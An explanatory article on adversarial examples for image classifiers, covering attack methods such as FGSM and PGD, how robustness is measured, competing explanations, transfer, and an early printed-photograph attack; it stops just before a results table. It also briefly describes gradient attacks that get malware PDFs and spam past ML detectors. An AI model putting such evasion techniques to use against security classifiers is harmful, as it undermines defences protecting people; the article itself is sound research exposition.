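# Adversarial examples in the physical world and how defences against them are tested

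## What an adversarial example is and what an attack can measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made a small, deliberate change to so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to it. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with both confidence figures.

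Images are the most studied case, but spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants also depend on classifiers that somebody may want to fool. Even where nobody does, an attack is a way to search for the worst case, which random testing is bad at finding. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Researchers have proposed many defences, meaning changes to a model or its training that should stop such attacks. According to the same paper, most of these were quickly broken once other people tested them. The practical difficulty is therefore telling a robust defence from one that has only defeated the attacks tried on it.

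### From pixels to a loss

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. A classifier maps that list to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer before the output produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities:

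$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes takes a picture of a panda and outputs the logits 2.0 for panda, 1.0 for gibbon and 0.1 for bear. Softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, which here is panda.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, here $-\ln 0.659 = 0.417$. If a change to the picture shifts the logits to 1.2, 1.8 and 0.1, the probability of "panda" falls to 0.317, the loss rises to 1.149 and the predicted label changes to "gibbon". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

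An attack can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, where $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. The gradient has one number per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which already computes gradients during training, computes all of these numbers in a single call.

### How much change to allow

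A test has to limit how much an attack can change an image, because without a limit anyone could make a network misread a panda by pasting a gibbon over it. Most work on images measures the change with one of three distances, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes together. For example, an attack might change a grey picture of four pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90).

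- The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance by which the attacker may change the input. The altered picture's largest pixel change is 0.04, so it is within an L∞ budget of 0.05 but not within a budget of 0.03.

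The choice of distance matters a good deal for images of realistic size. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. An L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, which papers write as 8, 8/255 or, rounded, 0.031, lets an attacker change every value by up to that amount. The result can be at an L0 distance of 1,024, meaning every pixel has changed, and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. For a malicious program, the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker needs a file that still does its damage.

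### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows and what changes the attacker may make. The threat model should also specify the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class and is harder to carry out. The difference matters on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore also targeted the class that the network rated least likely for each picture, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

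A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker does not, but may still be able to send the model inputs and see its answers. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the resulting adversarial examples fool the real target too. The tendency of adversarial examples to carry over from one model to another is called transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise testing a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, following the rule in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret.

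### Two routes to the same discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013, two groups with different aims introduced the modern, gradient-based form of attack.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, the online posting of a 2013 conference paper) treats evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The attack follows the gradient downhill and, whenever a step goes too far, projects the point back onto the edge of the allowed region. In an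 example with handwritten digits, it made the classifier label a 3 as a 7. On PDF files the attack could only add keywords, because removing content tends to break the file, but five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Attackers with only a substitute model, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well.

The other group wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would alter a label, and expected to see the object or its background visibly change. For a picture $x$ with $m$ values and a chosen wrong label $l$, they posed the problem of finding a perturbation $r$ that would

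$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The problem is hard to solve exactly because the constraint $f(x+r)=l$ is either met or not, which gives no gradient to follow. The paper replaced the constraint with a penalty and used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise $c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$, searching over the constant $c$ for a close picture that the network labelled $l$. The resulting changes were nearly invisible. One figure shows assorted altered photographs, all of which the network AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The paper also coined the name "adversarial examples".

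Small adversarial changes can cause far more errors than much larger random noise. In one comparison, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced a network's accuracy to 0%.

In the same experiments, adversarial examples transferred unevenly between models. Digits altered to fool one linear classifier also fooled a network with two hidden layers 35.9% of the time, while random noise of the same average size never fooled it. Digits made for that network fooled the linear classifier only 13.7% of the time, not much above its ordinary error rate of 10%. A black-box attack that relies on transfer may therefore succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the target's robustness.

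### FGSM, its iterated form and PGD

L-BFGS is slow. The panda came from a much cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The method computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the gradient for four pixels is (0.8, −0.1, 0.002, −2.3) and the budget ε is 0.03, the changes are (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03). The method can ignore the magnitudes because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. If the loss were linear in the input, this single step would be the best possible attack within the budget. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

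The loss of a real network curves, and a gradient measured at the original picture can point the wrong way by the end of a long step. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\big\}$$

Each round recomputes the gradient at the current picture $x_t$, moves every value by a small amount α, and then clips the result. Clipping returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" used α = 1 and, for ε = 8, ten rounds. To aim at a chosen class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that class.

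Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is almost the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\big)$$

where Π, the projection, moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget that is just clipping. What PGD adds in practice is the starting point, a random position within the budget instead of the original picture. A run that begins somewhere unhelpful can then be repeated from elsewhere, and the attacker keeps the best result.

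Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better, but acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack as well as the model. The table illustrates this with one network from Mądry and colleagues, who trained it on adversarial examples generated during training (adversarial training) and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Every attacked row uses the same weights and the same budget (ε = 8 out of 255).

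| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who had run only the weakest of these attacks would have reported that the network was nearly invulnerable. An attack not in the table might reduce its accuracy below 45.8%.

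The reason is a matter of logic. Write $C(x)$ for the label the model gives to $x$. An input is truly robust if $C(x+\delta)=y$ for every perturbation δ within the budget. An attack tries a limited number of perturbations and submits one, $\delta_A$, and the tester records whether $C(x+\delta_A)=y$. An input that withstands every δ also withstands $\delta_A$, but the reverse does not follow. Hence

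$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, because anyone can feed the resulting image to the model and check. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have been too short, started in the wrong place or followed a useless gradient. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

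Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, uses the result of the most damaging of three attacks for each image, but warns that even this may be too optimistic.

People have misread failed attacks from the start. Biggio and Roli give the example of a PDF malware detector that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. The most aggressive evasion Šrndić and Laskov could devise worked on 0.025% of malicious files. They attributed the low rate to the detector's nonlinear decision function, which they thought was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and gradient descent does not require inverting that function. They later used a gradient attack to show that such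 detectors were vulnerable.

Biggio and colleagues' neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors because the attack was getting stuck. The networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stalled after a few steps or never began. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the search started moving and many more files got past the same networks.

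A certificate is a proof that $C(x+\delta)=y$ for all $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, the condition that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses to separate certified from empirical defences. The share of test inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack within the budget can push accuracy below it. One technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with the range it could take under attack and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change. But the ranges are usually wider than any real input could produce, so the method fails to certify many inputs that are safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates in general as rigorous but often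 conservative.

The gap between the two bounds can be large. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests a text classifier built on Mamba, a design for processing sequences, against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms. The ordinarily trained model kept about 50% accuracy under attack, but interval bounds certified 0%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

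A certified share needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the same work, some networks trained to be certifiable ended up giving nearly every document the same label. Substituting synonyms has little effect on such networks, so their certified share stayed close to their ordinary accuracy, which was 51.9% in one run. Carlini and colleagues also point out that the proofs generally cover only the particular inputs already checked and give no guarantee for a new one.

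## Why a small change can flip a prediction

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the cause affects what a defence can achieve. If the cause is a flaw in particular models, better training might remove it. If attacks exploit the same patterns that make a classifier accurate, a defence may have to stop the classifier from using some of them, which would probably reduce its accuracy. In the simplest explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the model's output.

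### The linear argument

Consider a classifier that multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

A positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". An attacker who may change every value by at most ε adds a perturbation η, which moves the score by

$$\Delta s = \sum_i w_i \eta_i, \qquad |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Each term is as large as possible when $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. No terms then cancel, so the largest possible rise is

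$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. On a linear model, FGSM finds exactly this perturbation.

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values. If a logistic classifier gives each value a weight of size 0.01, and each value can change by at most 8/255, changing one value moves the score by at most 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 in the right directions can move it by 0.96. That is enough to lower a score of 0.5 to −0.46, which reduces the predicted probability of "panda" from 62% to 39%.

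If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of the sum is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017 here. The attack is $\sqrt{n}$ times stronger than random noise of the same size, which is about 55 times here and about 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. Cancellation also makes random noise a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random changes of size ε at every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

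Designers deliberately keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. Many are built from units whose output is linear on either side of a switching point. When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily changed an image of a digit along the attack direction, the network's logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near a stored point. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the piecewise-linear network. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

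Linearity in many dimensions makes a large shift in the score possible, but whether that shift changes the label depends on how far the classifier's weights separate the classes. Adding inputs gives an attacker more values to alter, but it can also raise the original score. A shift of 0.96 flips the label when the original score is 0.5, but not when it is 15. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the formal argument from linearity unconvincing and defined classes of images on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. They added that the altered digits that fool a linear classifier look very different from the altered photographs that fool GoogLeNet.

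### Blind spots and tilted boundaries

Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity. In one version, adversarial examples are tiny pockets of error scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed because the errors they found filled broad, continuous regions. They also tested whether the errors were quirks of individual models, which averaging several models' predictions should remove. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made to fool only one member.

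An attacker can also find errors that are peculiar to one network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed the PGD attack so that each step pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. With ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. The network therefore has both errors of its own and errors it shares with others, and the choice of attack determines which kind a tester finds.

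Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the angle of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Suppose pictures differ mainly along one direction, with pandas at +1 and gibbons at −1, and hardly vary along a second. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (1, 10) give these pictures the same labels, because the second coordinate is always near zero. The distance from a panda to the boundary is $|s|/\|w\|_2$, where $s$ is the classifier's score. This distance is 1 for the first classifier and $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, for the second. The second classifier's boundary is tilted so far that it passes close to every picture, and an attacker can cross it with a small step in a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary.

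In this account, overfitting causes the tilt. With strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, a linear classifier approached one that picks the class with the nearest average image, and the problem almost disappeared. With very weak regularisation, the boundary tilted and strong adversarial examples appeared. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. Overfitting is harder to accept as a general cause because different models, trained on different data, often assign the same wrong class to an altered picture. If each model had merely overfitted its own data, there would be little reason to expect the same errors.

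### High dimensions, little data and small models

The geometry of the input space may also put errors close to most inputs, whatever the model. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric, high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. They proved that, for a given error rate, the average distance from a point to the nearest error has an upper bound that is the same for every model.

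A sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions illustrates the idea behind the bound. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, those errors are furthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. Almost all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, because any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. The cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.042 from it, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.086.

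*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that one network trained on the spheres made no errors on 20 million samples, though its true error rate could still be one in ten million.

The bound still allows a classifier to be robust, even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points within a certain distance of each other. Points on the inner sphere all link up, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated, and a small perturbation does not change this. After training on a modest amount of data, the resulting classifier satisfies the bound because it makes almost no errors, with or without an attack. Photographs are also not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the bound as a warning about geometry that leaves robustness on real images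 possible.

A classifier can be fragile because it was trained on too little clean data. Nakkiran showed this with a task trivial for people, telling all-white images from all-black ones of the same size as CIFAR-10 pictures. Pixel values were near +1 or −1, with random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. Even with 3,072 inputs, a simple linear classifier can solve this task perfectly when each pixel is changed by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network, ResNet-18, on 10,000 images until it reached 99.9% accuracy on them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the network's prediction for almost every test image.

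Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. The network seems to have learned the right boundary early and then bent it sharply to fit the mislabelled images. The experiment shows that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but because the effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels, it doesn't show how many adversarial examples on ordinary photographs are due to overfitting.

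A model can also be too simple to be robust. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with enough hidden units can, but training is not guaranteed to find such a solution. When they trained on adversarial examples, they enlarged their digit network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Size alone does not make a network robust, since the network that failed on white and black squares had far more capacity than the task needed and used it to memorise wrong labels.

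### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many adversarial examples come from patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favour ears and tails over any other pattern that works equally well. The explanations above, by contrast, all treat adversarial examples as some kind of error.

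They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is a non-robust feature. For example, suppose that each of the 3,072 pixels in a grey picture is on average 0.01 brighter for one class and 0.01 darker for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single pixel identifies the class only 52% of the time, and a person would see only noise, but the average over all the pixels is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can shift that average by 0.031, from +0.01 to −0.021, and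 the feature then indicates the wrong class almost every time. This is the linear argument again, but it also explains why a classifier would learn such weights, since they are accurate on unaltered pictures.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
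2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "dogs become cats".
3. Attack the image until the classifier assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation has an L2 size of at most 0.5, so a dog still looks like a dog.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. The dog is now called a cat.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
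6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network did much better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than the 10% expected from guessing, and it also did well on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

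| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because anything visible in the picture predicts the wrong answer. Dog shapes always carry the label "cat", so a network that relied on shape would call ordinary dogs cats. To classify ordinary images correctly, the new network had to learn the faint cat-like patterns that the attack had added and then recognise them in real cats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

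### What the replies changed

In one of several experimental replies to the paper in 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh tested whether the attack had added faint traces of visible, robust features to the images. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 images with random target classes, so some leakage had occurred. Trained on the fixed-rule images, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. The 63.3% result from the random-class images should therefore be discounted somewhat, but this objection doesn't weaken the 43.7% result from the fixed-rule images.

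Another objection was that the new network had simply copied the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training set. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, with the images themselves unaltered. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels can pass on what the first model has learned, a form of distillation, even without adversarial perturbations.

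In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that the effect also appears between different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights and must be learning features that help with the task, as they had claimed. They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, which the first network labels just as consistently. In Nakkiran's wrong-label experiment, a new network trained on those examples scored 2.5% on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% for examples made with ordinary PGD in the same set-up. If consistent labels were enough for distillation, both sets should have worked.

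Engstrom and colleagues also narrowed their thesis to the claim that fixing bugs will not be enough to prevent adversarial examples while models also rely on non-robust features. They had not meant to rule out bugs, or causes other than the dataset.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that learn without labels. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on ordinary images. The lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, and they concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the idea that non-robust features capture something essential about the images,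 but it matters less for explaining attacks on classifiers trained with labels, where the shortcuts do work.

Some evidence for robust features depends on the attack budget. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the classifier still relied on non-robust features, which ordinary training could apparently assemble even from the filtered images.

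Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. They retrained the attacked network four times from different random starts and averaged the copies' outputs. If an altered image moves this average about as far as a real change of class would, the attack has probably changed a shared feature. If the average barely moves, the image is a bug specific to the attacked network. When they counted movements below a tenth of the normal distance between classes as bugs, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The measure treats transfer between copies as the sign of a feature, so it cannot independently show that features cause transfer.

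Removing bugs did little for robustness at larger budgets. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L∞ change needed to alter a shared feature stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The network's accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.6%. Such a method can look helpful in a test with a tiny budget even though the main weakness remains.

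Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to avoid robust features. They wanted to make the faces in the training data harder to reconstruct. The networks remained accurate but became easier to attack. This result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the method reverses adversarial training and so pushes the networks fairly directly towards vulnerability.

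### Features that share neurons

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. They often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but it can store more than 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once.

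An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose one feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. An ordinary image that fully activates three of the others adds 0.15 to the first feature's reading. An attack that activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.1 adds 0.5. As in the linear argument, many small contributions add up, but here they come from features inside the network.

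Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one particular arrangement. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they relied on indirect signs. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's output into separate features, reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately. In the last stage, PGD images also activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*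 (Arora et al., 2026) more cautiously describes the overlap between features as a potential target for attacks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in a small linear network to predict which perturbation would best turn one class into another. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

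The theory fit image classifiers less well. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers, a common type of image network, to pass everything through a narrow layer before choosing a class. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. In networks without a narrow layer, heavy weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79. Superposition is therefore sufficient to cause adversarial examples, as Stevinson and colleagues conclude, but something else must explain many of the attacks on networks with enough dimensions to avoid it.

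### Why attacks transfer between models

Transfer is a useful test of these accounts because several of them give no reason to expect it. Isolated blind spots should rarely coincide in two networks. High-dimensional geometry may explain why every input has an error nearby, but not why two models would have errors in the same places. Tilted boundaries would produce transfer only if both models' boundaries tilted the same way, and overfitting would do so only if both models had fitted the same noise in a similar way.

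According to the linear account, adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn roughly the same linear function, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with adversarial digits made for a deep network. When a simple softmax classifier also misclassified one, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

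Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because non-robust features are in the data, and networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same ones. To test this, they trained five architectures on images that had been altered to make a ResNet-50 predict a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule, and labelled with that class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they didn't transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

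Superposition could explain how shared data leads to shared weaknesses. The best attack depends only on the angles between feature directions, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations across all the features made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98% transferred. A defence that only rearranges a network's features could therefore block most transferred attacks without removing the network's own adversarial examples.

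## The first printed and photographed adversarial images

The attacks described so far change a network's input directly. Many real systems get their input from a camera or scanner that an attacker may be unable to tamper with. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had assumed an attacker who could feed data straight into the classifier, and in 2016 they tested a weaker attacker who could only put a printed picture in front of a camera. Printing shifts colours and photography adds blur and noise, so a change of a few brightness steps might be lost.

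### The experiment

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in three ways: with FGSM, with its iterated form, and with the iterated form aimed at the class the network rated least likely. They limited the change to each pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps on the 0–255 scale. They did not adjust any of the attacks for the printer or the camera.

1. They laid out clean pictures and their adversarial versions side by side on a page, with a QR code in each corner.
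2. They printed the page at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer.
3. They photographed it by hand with a Nexus 5X phone.
4. A program found the four QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture.
5. Inception v3 classified both the cut-out pictures and the original files.

If the program missed a corner, they discarded the photograph. They usually lost 3% to 6% of the photographs this way, and never more than 10%. They left the lighting, distance and angle uncontrolled so that the photographs would vary, but always worked in normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page.

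They ran two batches of 102 pictures for each attack and budget. They chose the first batch at random. For the second, they took only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, with at least 80% confidence in its top prediction. This second batch represents an attacker who can choose the picture and tests it on a computer before printing.

### The destruction rate

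Accuracy on the photographs mixes several effects, because the network also makes mistakes on clean pictures and some attacks fail before anyone prints them. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that a transformation undoes. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network labels picture $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not. For clean pictures $x_k$, their adversarial versions $x'_k$ and a transformation $T$, such as printing and photographing, the rate is

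$$d = \frac{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1-c(x'_k)\big)\,c\big(T(x'_k)\big)}{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1-c(x'_k)\big)}$$

The denominator is the number of pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack but not after it. The numerator is the number of those pictures that it classifies correctly again after the transformation.

Suppose the network labels eight of ten pictures correctly, and the attack fools it on six of those eight. After printing and photography, the network labels two of the six correctly again, so the destruction rate is 2/6, or 33%. The other four pictures don't count because there was no successful attack to undo.

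### Stronger on screen, weaker on paper

The table gives the results for the largest budget, ε = 16. The first four columns of figures are for the random pictures, and the last is for the pictures chosen for confident mistakes.

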